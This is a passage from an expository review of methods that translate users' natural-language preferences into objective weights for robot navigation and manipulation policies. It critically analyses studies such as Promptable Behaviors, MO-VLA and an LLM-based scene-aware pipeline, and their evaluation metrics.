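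How often participants used each phrase changed little with the number the scale assigned to it. "Strongly more important", for example, made up 22% of answers with Saaty's scale and 18% with the balanced one. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen take this as a sign that people chose the words without considering the numbers. If so, the scale's designer determined much of the resulting ratio. In the kitchen example, a ratio of 3.8 selects A and 1.4 selects B.

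The numbers people gave directly may not measure their preferences well either. In one of the points methods, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may use numbers only to put the criteria in order. The choice of method affected the final decision less than it affected the weights, and 69% of participants had the same top-ranked job under all five methods.

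A translator could therefore ignore "moderately" and "much" and keep only the ranking, but this might lose useful information. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* describes a simulation of people whose judgements contained random errors but were right on average. Judged ratios led to better decisions than rankings under some levels of error. A fixed verbal scale could do worse than this simulation suggests, because if most speakers mean 1.5 by "moderately", reading it as 3 consistently overstates the ratio.

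### Importance depends on the range

Even a precise ratio has no definite meaning unless the speaker and the robot use it to compare the same things. According to Hayashi, one of the main criticisms of the AHP is that people may interpret "importance" differently if the question doesn't mention how good or bad the outcomes can be.

In the carpeted house from the previous section, for example, carpet on every route shrinks the differences in noise to a tenth of what they were. If the robot rescales its rewards for each house so that the loudest route always earns 0 for quiet and the quietest earns 1, the three routes earn exactly what they did before the carpet. A user who gave speed and quiet equal weight in the old house should now give them about 0.91 and 0.09, because going from 0 to 1 for quiet is now a tenth as valuable. With those weights, the robot would take route A. If the user says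 again that the two are equally important, the robot takes route B, which is slower and only slightly quieter.

People tend to make this mistake. In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the range of outcomes and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. The bias was larger when people judged ratios directly than when the experimenters estimated the weights by regression. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) summarises such studies with an index that is 0 when people don't adjust their weights and 1 when they adjust fully. On this index, von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

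One study in Monat's review suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of their six experiments. In the sixth, they used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, and the weights did respond to the range. People may already have a usual range in mind for familiar qualities. Someone who says that quiet is important is probably thinking of how noisy household machines can be, not of how much the routes available that evening differ.

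In swing weighting, the analyst asks about the range explicitly. The person imagines an option that is at its worst on every objective, then says which objective they would first move from worst to best. That change gets 100 points. The person gives fewer points to the next most valuable change, and so on through the list. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights. In the original house, a user might give 100 points to the change from the slowest route to the fastest and 60 to the change from the loudest to the quietest. The weight on speed is then 0.63, and the robot takes B. After the carpeting, the second change might deserve only 6 points. The weight on speed rises to 0.94, and the robot takes A.

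This helps, but people still adjust too little. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared swing weighting with direct judgements of importance and with explicit trade-offs. Monat reports index values of 0.12 for direct judgements, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

An index of 0.62 may not be enough when the options hardly differ on the objective with the highest weight. In Monat's example, a buyer chooses among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest is the worst or joint worst on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other three objectives 0.1 each. Every scale runs from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best. The cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0 (Monat's text has 0.3, but the table's figures give 3.0), so the buyer gives up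 a better car to save $200. With Monat's fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

Monat keeps people's importance judgements as they are and changes the scales. Each scale runs from the worst to the best value in the person's experience, not just among the options at hand, so a $200 difference in price stays small on the scale. On a household robot's noise scale, 0 might be as loud as a vacuum cleaner and 1 silent. This suits spoken instructions better than swing weighting does, because the available range changes with every trip and users won't answer a series of questions each time. It works only if the robot's scale resembles the user's own.

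### "Fast" compared with what?

Many instructions, such as "go fast" and "don't get too close", describe a behaviour without saying how important it is. The meaning of "fast" and "close" depends on a comparison class, the group of things the speaker has in mind as a standard. A walking pace is fast for a robot in a nursery and slow for one in a warehouse.

Lassiter and Goodman built a probabilistic model of such adjectives. *Warm (for winter)* (Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman, 2017) describes it in three steps. Let x be the robot's speed, c the comparison class, P_c(x) the probability of each speed within that class, and θ the threshold above which a speed counts as fast.

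- A literal listener hears "fast", rules out speeds below the threshold and keeps the rest in proportion: L₀(x | fast, θ) ∝ P_c(x) if x > θ, and 0 otherwise.
- A speaker tends to choose the words that make the true speed most probable to that listener: S₁(fast | x, θ) ∝ L₀(x | fast, θ)^α, where a larger α means a more consistent choice.
- The actual listener knows neither the speed nor the threshold, and works out both together: L₁(x, θ | fast) ∝ S₁(fast | x, θ) · P_c(x) · P(θ).

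Suppose indoor robots move at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2 metres per second, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that α is 1, the speaker's only alternative is to say nothing, and the threshold for "fast" is equally likely to lie just below any of the four speeds. After hearing that the robot was moving fast, the listener assigns the four speeds probabilities of about 0.12, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.22. The expected speed rises from 0.63 to 0.79 metres per second, but all four speeds remain possible. If the comparison class were outdoor robots that move twice as fast, the listener would expect about 1.58 metres per second after hearing the same word.

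The full model also includes a penalty for speaking. According to Linglib, an online library of linguistic models, the most probable threshold is intermediate. With a very low threshold, almost everything counts as "fast" and the word carries little information, while a very high one makes the word rarely true.

Tessler and colleagues extended the model to cases where the listener also has to infer the comparison class. For example, they told participants that Tanya lives in Maryland, steps outside in winter and says "It's warm". Participants chose whether she meant warm relative to other winter days or to other days of the year. The researchers analysed answers from 262 participants, using 15 categories of people, objects, videos and days. As the model predicted, participants generally preferred the narrower class. In winter they did so more often for "warm" than for "cold", since a winter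 day is unlikely to be warm by the standards of the whole year, and in summer they did so more often for "cold".

If the same reasoning holds for commands, "go fast" in a nursery should mean fast for a nursery, not close to the robot's top speed. "Go slowly" would be harder to interpret there, because it could mean slow for a nursery or slow for robots in general. Tessler and colleagues tested descriptions, not commands, so this is only an extrapolation.

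Knowing the threshold for "fast" isn't enough to determine the weights. If the word means a speed reward of at least 0.6 in the kitchen example, A and B both qualify, and any weight on speed above 0.3 leads to one of them. The adjective narrows down the behaviour but doesn't specify how much noise the user would accept for more speed.

### What silence means

A user who says "quiet matters most" hasn't said how speed compares with distance from people, but the translator still has to give both a weight. The robot's usual weights might be 0.2 for quiet, 0.2 for speed and 0.6 for distance.

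| How the translator treats silence | Quiet | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't care about the other objectives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every weight vector that fits the words is equally likely | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The usual balance between the other objectives still applies | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

With the first set of weights, the robot gains nothing by keeping its distance from people. The second changes the rate at which the robot trades speed against distance from 3:1 to 1:1, even though it looks neutral and the user said nothing about that trade-off. The third keeps the rate at 3:1. It is usually the safest interpretation if the designer chose sensible defaults, but it will be wrong for a user whose preferences were never close to those defaults.

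Users sometimes don't mention an objective because they don't know it exists. A person looking for their keys is unlikely to have an opinion on how Hwang and colleagues' robot should balance house exploration against object exploration. They may still care about the consequences, since both rewards affect how long the search takes.

People also leave out what they expect any listener to assume, which is why Hwang and colleagues do not treat success as one of the user's preferences. The translator can estimate how likely a user who cared about an objective would have been to mention it. If the robot has just asked whether speed or quiet matters more and the user answers "speed", the omission of quiet is informative. But hardly anyone who calls "come quickly" would add "and don't knock anyone over", so leaving it out gives no information about how much they care.

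## Asking a language model for the weights

Most people who hear "my child is asleep" can work out how a robot should behave, and large language models have learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text. The simplest language-to-weights translator uses that knowledge and needs no additional training. The designer describes the objectives to an existing model, adds the user's sentence and asks for a weight for each objective. Hwang and colleagues built one with ChatGPT in 2023 for their household robot, whose policy accepts new weights without retraining.

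### What the prompt contains

*Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2024) gives the full prompt. The prompt first describes the task, in which a robot in a simulated house has to find an object and several objectives determine how it searches. It then defines each objective in one or two sentences. Time efficiency, for example, means using as few steps as possible. The definitions contain no reward values, so ChatGPT can judge how important an objective sounds but not how much difference a weight of 0.6 will make.

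The prompt then requires ChatGPT to return five weights that sum to 1. The weights "should be spiked", with the most important objective weighted far above the least important. The prompt then gives six in-context examples that Hwang and colleagues collected from six human experts. Each consists of a scenario, a rationale and an answer.

| Scenario in the example | Time | Path | House exploration | Object exploration | Safety |
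|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child is asleep, so the robot must make no noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The user is about to be late for work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An object is missing, and a brief look in every room didn't find it | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.067 |
| The robot must not damage expensive furniture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The user is recording a video and wants little movement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
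| The user needs a vase for a party but has plenty of time | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.033 |

The rationales show how the weights are calculated. A single priority gets 0.6, and the other four objectives share the remaining 0.4 equally. Two joint priorities get 0.4 each. The user's scenario comes last, and the model follows the same pattern by writing a rationale and a list of five numbers, which becomes the policy's weight vector. In a demonstration on the slides of Hwang and colleagues, the language route followed the single-priority rule, producing 0.6 for safety and 0.1 for each of the other objectives.

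The users' sentences do not determine the number 0.6. If a user has said only that one of five objectives matters most, and every weight vector that fits is equally likely, the average weight is about 0.46 for that objective and 0.14 for each of the others. The main objective then counts 3.4 times as much as any other, compared with six times under the rule in the examples. The prompt also tells the model to produce spiked weights and not fairly even ones, but a user who wants a balance, such as a search that is both reasonably quick and reasonably careful, should get fairly even weights.

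The rule gives equal weights to the objectives the user doesn't mention. The prompt for the robot's other task, moving as far as possible from its starting point, is less consistent about omissions. That task has three objectives. In the example "Safety is key", the two unmentioned objectives get 0.2 each. When the user asks for safety first and then exploration, time efficiency gets 0, so the robot gets no reward for hurrying. In another example, the two objectives the user left out get 0.4 each because the user called the number of steps unimportant. Each choice is defensible, but the six examples don't give the model a clear rule for what an omission means. The published scores for predicted weights cover only the object search.

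Noise causes a different problem, because none of the five objectives measures sound. In the sleeping-child example, a request for silence puts 0.6 on safety. In the video example, the user also complains about noise, but time and path efficiency get 0.4 each and safety gets 0.067. Both choices make some sense, because a robot can be noisy by bumping into things or by driving around for a long time. But the safety reward only counts nearby spots that the robot can't reach, and a better language model would still have only the same five objectives to choose from.

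The 2023 formula by Hwang and colleagues applied the safety penalty only while the target was in view. Their 2024 supplement instead applies it only while the target is out of view, which covers the search itself and seems more likely to be what they intended.

### How close ChatGPT came to the experts

Hwang and colleagues tested the translator on five scenarios. In the first, the user is late for a meeting. In the others, the user wants to check an appliance with a robot that is low on battery, has just moved in and wants a video of the layout, has rearranged the house and forgotten where things are, or needs an object at midnight while a child sleeps. Human experts chose a weight vector for each scenario, and the score is the cosine similarity between the experts' vector v and the predicted vector w:

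cos(w, v) = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The score is 1 when the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 when they put weight on entirely different objectives.

They tried the prompt in four forms: plain, with the six examples, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and with both. The supplement adds scores for Llama-2-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

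| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.530 | 0.314 |
| With examples | 0.529 | 0.360 |
| With reasoning | 0.614 | 0.313 |
| With both | 0.482 | 0.287 |

Reasoning helped ChatGPT and made no difference to Llama, while the combination was worst for both. The table has no error bars, and a language model's answers can vary between runs. With only five scenarios, one different answer could change a score by more than most of the gaps between the prompts.

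The examples did not help ChatGPT, which is still strange because two of the test scenarios almost repeat them. The midnight search resembles the first example, and the user who is late for a meeting resembles the one who is late for work. Copying the answers from those examples should have produced sensible weights in both cases.

A mistake in the prompt may explain this. The prompt lists the objectives in the order time, path, house exploration, safety, object exploration. In the 2023 version by Hwang and colleagues, the answers for the sleeping child and the expensive furniture have 0.6 in fifth place, which belongs to object exploration, but according to the rationales beside them, safety should get 0.6. In the examples about the missing object and the vase, the fifth number does stand for object exploration. A model that followed the prompt's examples closely could easily have put the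 weight for safety in the wrong place.

The 2024 supplement puts 0.6 in the correct position, fourth, in both examples, but ChatGPT's four scores are the same as in the 2023 version. The mistake may have been only in the printed text, or Hwang and colleagues may have corrected the prompt without repeating the experiment. The misplaced weights are therefore only a possible reason for the result.

Other kinds of input did better on the same measure. To give a demonstration, the user steers the simulated robot through one search. An optimiser then looks for the weights that make the policy most likely to take the same actions. The resulting weights had a similarity of 0.707.

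In a group comparison, the user sees two sets of trajectories that come from different regions of the weight space. One set might come from weights of at least 0.5 on safety and the other from weights of at least 0.5 on house exploration. The user picks the better set, and the system discards the region that produced the other one. After several rounds, the system selects the most likely weights from the remaining region. With two trajectories per group, 25 comparisons gave a similarity of 0.935, the highest of any method. This requires the user to look at 100 trajectories, compared with none for the language method.

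### What equal weights would score

A translator can earn a high cosine similarity without reading the instruction, so a score of 0.614 doesn't necessarily mean that its weights are more than halfway to a perfect match. Hwang and colleagues do not report the score for equal weights, which is easy to calculate and depends on how the experts distributed their weights.

| If the experts' weights were | Equal weights would score |
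|---|---|
| 1 on one objective | 0.447 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 on two objectives | 0.587 |
| 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others | 0.707 |
| 0.4 on two objectives and 0.067 on each of the others | 0.775 |

If the experts put all the weight on one objective, a score of 0.614 would be clearly better than equal weights. If they followed the same rule as the prompt's examples, equal weights would beat all four forms of ChatGPT. Readers can't tell which is the case from the score alone, and neither the 2023 version nor the 2024 supplement prints the experts' vectors.

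The same uncertainty makes it unclear how many scenarios ChatGPT got right. If ChatGPT and the experts both always gave 0.6 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others, a scenario would score 1 when they chose the same main objective and 0.375 when they didn't. Two correct choices out of five would then average 0.625. If the experts instead put all the weight on one objective and ChatGPT's weights stayed the same, three correct choices would average 0.632. ChatGPT's best result is close to both figures.

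Hwang and colleagues also report an index of how concentrated each method's weights are, which gives a clue about the experts' weights. They call it a generalized Gini index and don't give its formula, but it behaves like the ordinary Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. With five objectives, the ordinary coefficient ranges from 0, when the weights are equal, to 0.8, when one objective has all the weight.

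Two weight vectors on the slides of Hwang and colleagues support this reading. For the vector from a demonstration, the ordinary formula gives 0.348 and the published table has 0.347. For the vector from group comparisons, the formula gives 0.641, the same as the table's entry for ten comparisons of groups of five. The agreement is so close that each of these entries may describe a single scenario instead of an average over five.

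When users compared trajectories one pair at a time, the index was exactly 0.800, so that method must have put all the weight on one objective. After 500 comparisons, its similarity to the experts' weights was 0.897. An expert vector that close to a single-objective vector must strongly favor one objective, but it can still give some weight to the others. Equal weights would score between about 0.60 and 0.80 against such a vector, depending on how the smaller weights are distributed. If the 0.897 similarity was about the same in every scenario, ChatGPT's best prompt performed near the bottom of that range, and the other three prompts performed below it.

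ChatGPT's main problem was probably that it often gave the most weight to a different objective than the experts did, rather than how concentrated its weights were. Its concentration index was 0.388 with the plain prompt and 0.391 with reasoning, close to the 0.4 of the usual answers in the examples. If it had also chosen the experts' main objectives, it should have scored above 0.9 against vectors like those just described. Putting most of the weight on one objective lowers the similarity score when that objective is the wrong one. Llama's weights were more concentrated, with indexes from 0.568 to 0.675, and its similarity scores were lower.

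The low-battery scenario shows how easily this can happen. The user doesn't want the robot to "waste time" in unnecessary parts of the house, which sounds like a request for time efficiency. On the slides, comparisons for a similarly worded scenario gave path efficiency a weight of 0.682 and time efficiency a weight of 0. If a model gave time efficiency 0.6 and everything else 0.1, its weights would have a similarity of only 0.22 to those on the slides.

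The two objectives have similar names, but searches that prioritized time took less than half as many steps as those that prioritized path efficiency. The user cares about the battery and might well prefer the shorter search. In that case, the translation with the lower similarity score would be the better one.

### What people thought of the behaviour

Hwang and colleagues also asked five people to judge the robot's behaviour. For each method, they generated one trajectory per scenario from the predicted weights. A participant read a scenario and chose between the trajectory meant for it and one meant for another scenario. The win rate is how often participants chose the intended trajectory.

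| Input from the user | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 comparisons between groups of two | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons between groups of five | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| One instruction, ChatGPT with reasoning | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| 50 comparisons between single trajectories | 0.358 | 0.552 |

A translator that always returned equal weights would have a win rate of about 0.5, because the robot would get the same weights in every scenario and people could do no better than chance. ChatGPT's win rate of 0.600 is therefore evidence that its weights contained some information about what the user had asked for, even though equal weights might have matched its cosine similarity.

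Language ranks fourth of these five methods by similarity but second by win rate. Matching the experts' weights more closely did not reliably produce behaviour that people found more suitable. The demonstration scored almost twice as high on similarity as the 50 single comparisons, but its win rate was only 0.004 higher. This is plausible because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the error in the weights. The experts' weights may also have been a poor guide to what the participants liked.

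However, the win rates are too imprecise to rank the methods. Hwang and colleagues report that each participant judged 50 pairs per method, for a total of 250 judgements per method. If these were independent, each win rate would have a standard error of about 0.03. ChatGPT's win rate would be more than three standard errors above chance, but its lead of 0.044 over the demonstration would be only about one standard error of the difference. Its deficit to the best group comparisons would also be roughly one standard error. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Hwang and colleagues report an average p-value of 0.021 from paired t-tests but don't say which methods they compared.

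Participants also never saw the trajectory from ChatGPT's weights next to the one from a demonstration or from the experts' weights for the same scenario. A method can therefore achieve a high win rate by making the robot behave very differently in each scenario, even if none of the behaviours is quite what the user wanted. For instance, a robot that rushes recklessly to the target would beat a slow, thorough search in the scenario about being late, though the user might have preferred something in between.

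Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these scores are a poor guide to how a current one would perform. A newer model would probably confuse the positions in a list less often, but it would still need information that the prompt leaves out, such as the size of each reward and the usual balance between objectives.

### Separating the task from the manner

Later work has extended the idea from navigation to robot arms. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, which usually learns one way of doing each task. It adds a parser, a small language-model component that splits the instruction into a task and a set of weights. For example, "open the drawer carefully" becomes the task "open the drawer" with weights of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. The task goes to the part of the model that interprets images and language, and the weights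 go to the part that chooses the movements.

The weights act through feature-wise linear modulation. A small network turns them into a scale δ and a shift β for each internal feature h of the movement controller, which uses δh + β instead of h. The controller first learns to imitate expert demonstrations, without any information about preferences. When MORL begins, δ is close to 1 and β is close to 0, so the weights have almost no effect and the robot keeps the skills it has learned. As it practises with many weight vectors, the scales and shifts begin to alter its movements. An additional penalty discourages large departures from the imitated behaviour.

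Yang and colleagues tested five instructions on a simulated drawer, using the words "rapidly", "swiftly", "balanced", "carefully" and "precisely". As the wording moved from "rapidly" to "precisely", the robot's efficiency reward fell and its safety reward rose. At the two ends, it performed nearly as well as separate controllers trained only for efficiency or only for safety. Those controllers and the original imitation policy hardly changed their behaviour across the five instructions.

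This is good evidence that the controller responds to weights, but much weaker evidence about the translation from words, because Yang and colleagues don't score the parser separately or ask people what weights the five words should have. With two objectives, the parser only has to place each word on a single scale, so a fixed list of five words and five numbers could have produced the same result. A harder test would include instructions that don't say how to perform the task, such as "open the drawer, there's a full glass on top".

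The order of the words is also open to question. "Precisely" is beyond "carefully" at the safety end of the scale, although precision is about accuracy and the safety reward increases when the arm uses smaller actions and moves more smoothly. The reward has no term for collisions or for the force on the drawer, so "carefully" here means gently and without jerks.

The weights also affect whether the robot completes the task. Yang and colleagues include the reward for completing the task in the efficiency objective. With a weight of 0.3 on efficiency, the robot gets only 30% of that reward for opening the drawer, and an arm that barely moves does well on safety. By contrast, Hwang and colleagues add a fixed reward of 10 for finding the object, regardless of the weights. Yang and colleagues' robot still learned to open the drawer, succeeding 88% of the time on average across a range of weights,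 compared with 60% for the imitation policy. But an average can hide failures when the weight on safety is high, as it would be for a user who says "carefully".

Yang and colleagues used *Promptable Behaviors* as a baseline, but they compared only the policies, not the translators. They rebuilt its policy on the same vision-language model as MO-VLA, joined the weights to the image features at the input, and trained it on the drawer task. MO-VLA earned a higher weighted return and succeeded more often. The two systems also used different learning algorithms, so modulation may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test without modulation, the controller's input had changed shape, so the controller had to start from random values, which would slow its learning whether or not modulation helps.

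### Training a translator

Designers can also train a module to predict weights instead of prompting a general model. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for chatbots, where the objectives are qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It started with existing data in which people had chosen the better of two answers to a prompt. A separate reward model scored the chosen answer on each objective, and a softmax function turned the scores into weights that sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a lower temperature would widen the gap. The module learned to predict these weights from the prompt alone. A chatbot trained with the predicted weights had a win rate of 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers, compared with 41.4% for fixed equal weights. On Arena-Hard, a harder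 benchmark, the win rates were 63.5% and 44.2%. These results show that tailoring weights to each prompt can be useful, but not that the weights match what users care about. A good answer to a question about baking may score highly on harmlessness simply because cake recipes are harmless, and the method would then treat harmlessness as a priority. The same mistake could occur with a robot that learned from preferred trajectories, because even a hurried search of an empty house would score well on distance from people.

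## Adding the scene and remembered preferences

The language models in the previous section received only text, so the user had to mention every relevant detail of the situation. Hwang and colleagues then kept the resulting weights fixed for the whole search. *Learning What Matters Now*, a paper on changing preferences, criticizes most multi-objective methods for also assuming constant weights.

The same sentence can call for different weights in different rooms, partly because the layout affects how high a weight must be to change the robot's route. "Don't get too close" may need a much higher weight in a cramped kitchen, where the only wider route is a long detour, than in an open hall. What people want also depends on the place. Naver Labs Europe's *Fast adaptation of reinforcement learned robot navigation skills to human preferences* gives the examples of a hospital, where a robot should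 move slowly to avoid alarming patients, and a warehouse, where the priority may be to reach a shelf as soon as possible.

It is hard to say which features of a scene should change the weights. *SensHRPS* (2025) describes the distances people prefer to keep from robots as highly dependent on context and difficult to generalise. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people, who pressed a button when they wanted it to stop. Each person did this in two rooms, one 2.5 metres wide and the other 5 metres wide. Room size affected how comfortable people felt, but the researchers detected no change in stopping distance. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when it held its arms straight out in front. A translator that considers only the room would miss this effect of the robot's posture.

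### From a camera image to four weights

Sethuraman and colleagues built a pipeline, published in March 2026, that divides the translation among three models. The first is a vision-language model, which takes an image and replies in text. The other two are language models. In symbols,

C = V(image), R_new = U(feedback, C, R_old), w = P(C, R_new).

V produces a scene description C, and U updates a set of rules R. P turns C and R into the weight vector w.

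Sethuraman and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for V. It lists the objects in view and their approximate distances, indicates whether anyone is present, and classifies the lighting as bright, gentle or low. It also names the type of room and summarises the scene in a sentence or two.

The rule updater, U, turns what the user says into a rule in plain language. Each rule pairs a preference with the conditions under which it applies: room type, lighting level, the presence of people, and relevant objects. If a user in the kitchen says "stay further away from me", the updater can add a rule to keep a larger distance from people in the kitchen. If the user later says "not quite that far", it can modify the rule, and if the user says "you can come close after all", it can delete the rule and write a new one. The updater also receives two permanent objectives, reaching the goal and avoiding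 collisions, so it can reject requests that conflict with them.

The updater looks for the conditions in the user's own words first and uses the scene description to fill gaps. This means guessing how widely the user wants the rule to apply. Someone who says "stay further away from me" in the kitchen may mean everywhere, or only while they are carrying hot pans. If the guess is too narrow, they will have to repeat the request in the living room, and if it is too broad, the robot will take unwanted detours. The user can at least read the rule and correct it, which would be much harder with a stored list of numbers.

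The preference translator, P, selects the rules that fit the current scene and returns weights for efficiency, obstacle distance, human distance and velocity. It also returns the rules it used and an explanation. Because the memory stores rules rather than weights, the robot's behaviour can change with the scene without a new instruction. In the robot experiments, a request to keep away from people produced a human-distance weight of at least 0.8 when a person was visible to the camera.

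### The policy that receives the weights

The pipeline builds on the navigation policy of de Heuvel and colleagues, which takes as input the weights, the goal, the person's position and distance readings from a laser scanner. Its reward for progress towards the goal doesn't depend on how long the trip takes. Only the efficiency objective, a penalty of 10 at every step, favours faster trips.

The distance objective penalises the robot when it is less than two metres from the person. The penalty at distance d is 10 × (2 − d)²/(2 − 0.3)², which gives about 0.9 at 1.5 metres, 3.5 at one metre and 10 at 30 centimetres. With equal weights, the robot should therefore add a step to its trip only if this avoids about three steps at a distance of one metre. At most distances, equal weights favour a quick trip over staying far from the person.

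De Heuvel and colleagues trained the policy with PD-MORL, an existing method that maximises the weighted return, as is usual, and also reduces the angle between the vector of expected returns and a normalised version of the weight vector. This second aim is meant to make the balance of returns follow the balance of weights. In 3,300 simulated trips with 33 weight settings, the robot always reached the goal without a collision. Two simpler policies that also received the weights succeeded in 45.4% and 54.5% of trips, though they used a different learning algorithm as well.

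With all the adjustable weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a policy trained only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. To keep that distance, the robot drove close to obstacles, and the user had no weight to discourage this. Training included only stationary people. When a simulated person walked towards the robot, it still avoided them but swerved more abruptly. The policy also worked without collisions on two real robots, with a tracking device supplying the position of a moving person.

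Sethuraman and colleagues added weights for obstacle distance and velocity and dropped the one for resemblance to a demonstrated path. They don't give the reward formulas behind the four weights, so it is unclear from the name alone whether a high "velocity" weight makes the robot faster or slower, although they used this objective to slow the robot down in their office experiment.

### How accurate were the weights?

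To test the translation, Sethuraman and colleagues wrote target weights by hand for 27 indoor scenes, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each objective. They ran the whole pipeline, with rules built from preferences people expressed in a user study, and measured how far the predicted weights were from the targets. The table gives the errors when the language model could return any number from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Efficiency | Obstacle distance | Human distance | Velocity | Published mean |
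|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The published means differ from the plain averages of the four errors (0.11, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.40), but both give the same order of models. Restricting the output to steps of 0.1 gave means of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.29 for the first three models, with no result for Gemini. The choice of model affected accuracy significantly more than the choice between continuous and stepped output.

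A translator that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of about 0.33 if the three targets were equally common, and its error could never exceed 0.5. Mistral's errors are well below that. Gemini's error of 0.81 for human distance means most of its answers must have been near the wrong end of the scale. It may have read a high weight as a request to come closer, or returned 0 when the target was 1. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem with stepped output, which raised its error for human distance from 0.15 to 0.61. A designer could detect a reversed scale by trying a few test sentences before connecting the model to a robot.

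The researchers set the targets, so a low error means agreement with them and not necessarily with the users. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now, but the size of the gaps between the models is a good reason to test any replacement on the same prompt.

In the user study, 24 participants each looked at a practice image and four other indoor scenes, and said how they would want a robot to move there. The researchers asked them to comment on route length, speed, and distance from people and obstacles. These topics match the four weights, so translating the comments was easier than it would be at home, where a robot might have to infer a preference from a remark like "my child is asleep".

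Participants then compared the output of Mistral Large and GPT-4o on seven-point scales. They rated Mistral's rules higher for interpretability (6.35 versus 6.08) and found its explanations easier to understand (5.88 versus 5.29). For the step from rules to weights, their ratings of the selected rules' relevance and the explanations' clarity did not differ significantly between the two models. Participants liked the text, but no robot carried out the resulting weight vectors during the study, and a weight with a clear and relevant explanation can still produce the wrong behaviour.

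### What the robot did

Sethuraman and colleagues tested behaviour separately, on a Toyota Human Support Robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. In each place, the robot drove between the same two points five times without a preference and five times with each of two requests. The trip times in the table are path length divided by average speed, so they are approximate.

| Place and request | Speed (m/s) | Distance to person (m) | Path length (m) | Trip time (s) |
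|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no preference | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 | 12 |
| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 | 16 |
| Office, slow down near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 | 31 |
| Home, no preference | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 | 14 |
| Home, keep away from people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 | 43 |
| Home, be efficient | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 33 |
| Supermarket, no preference | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 | 12 |
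| Supermarket, keep away from people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 | 27 |
| Supermarket, keep away from glass bottles | 0.19 | No person present | 2.59 | 14 |

Each request changed the corresponding measure in the intended direction. The robot kept farther from people in all three places, and its average distance from the glass bottles rose from 0.94 to 1.06 metres. The differences in distance to people were much larger than the variation between runs, so the effect was repeatable on these routes. Five runs along one route provide little evidence about other layouts or other ways of phrasing the request.

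The requests also changed behaviour that the user hadn't mentioned. In the home, asking the robot to keep its distance cut its speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second and roughly tripled the trip time. Some people would welcome the slower approach, but others would only want the robot to go round them.

The request for efficiency shortened the path by 30 centimetres, but the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14. Sethuraman and colleagues count this as a success because they define efficiency as taking the shortest path. The earlier policy by de Heuvel and colleagues treated efficiency as a penalty on time, which would have counted against the slower trip. A user who asks a robot to be efficient because they are in a hurry means efficiency in this earlier, time-based sense.

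A change of definition may be only part of the explanation. The robot drove at the same speed under the efficiency request as under the distance request, and stayed almost as far from the person (1.94 metres compared with 2.01). The translator may have given human distance a high weight in both cases, either because a person was in the scene or because the earlier rule was still in memory. The full weight vectors would help settle this, but Sethuraman and colleagues don't report them for these runs.

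### Delays and mistakes

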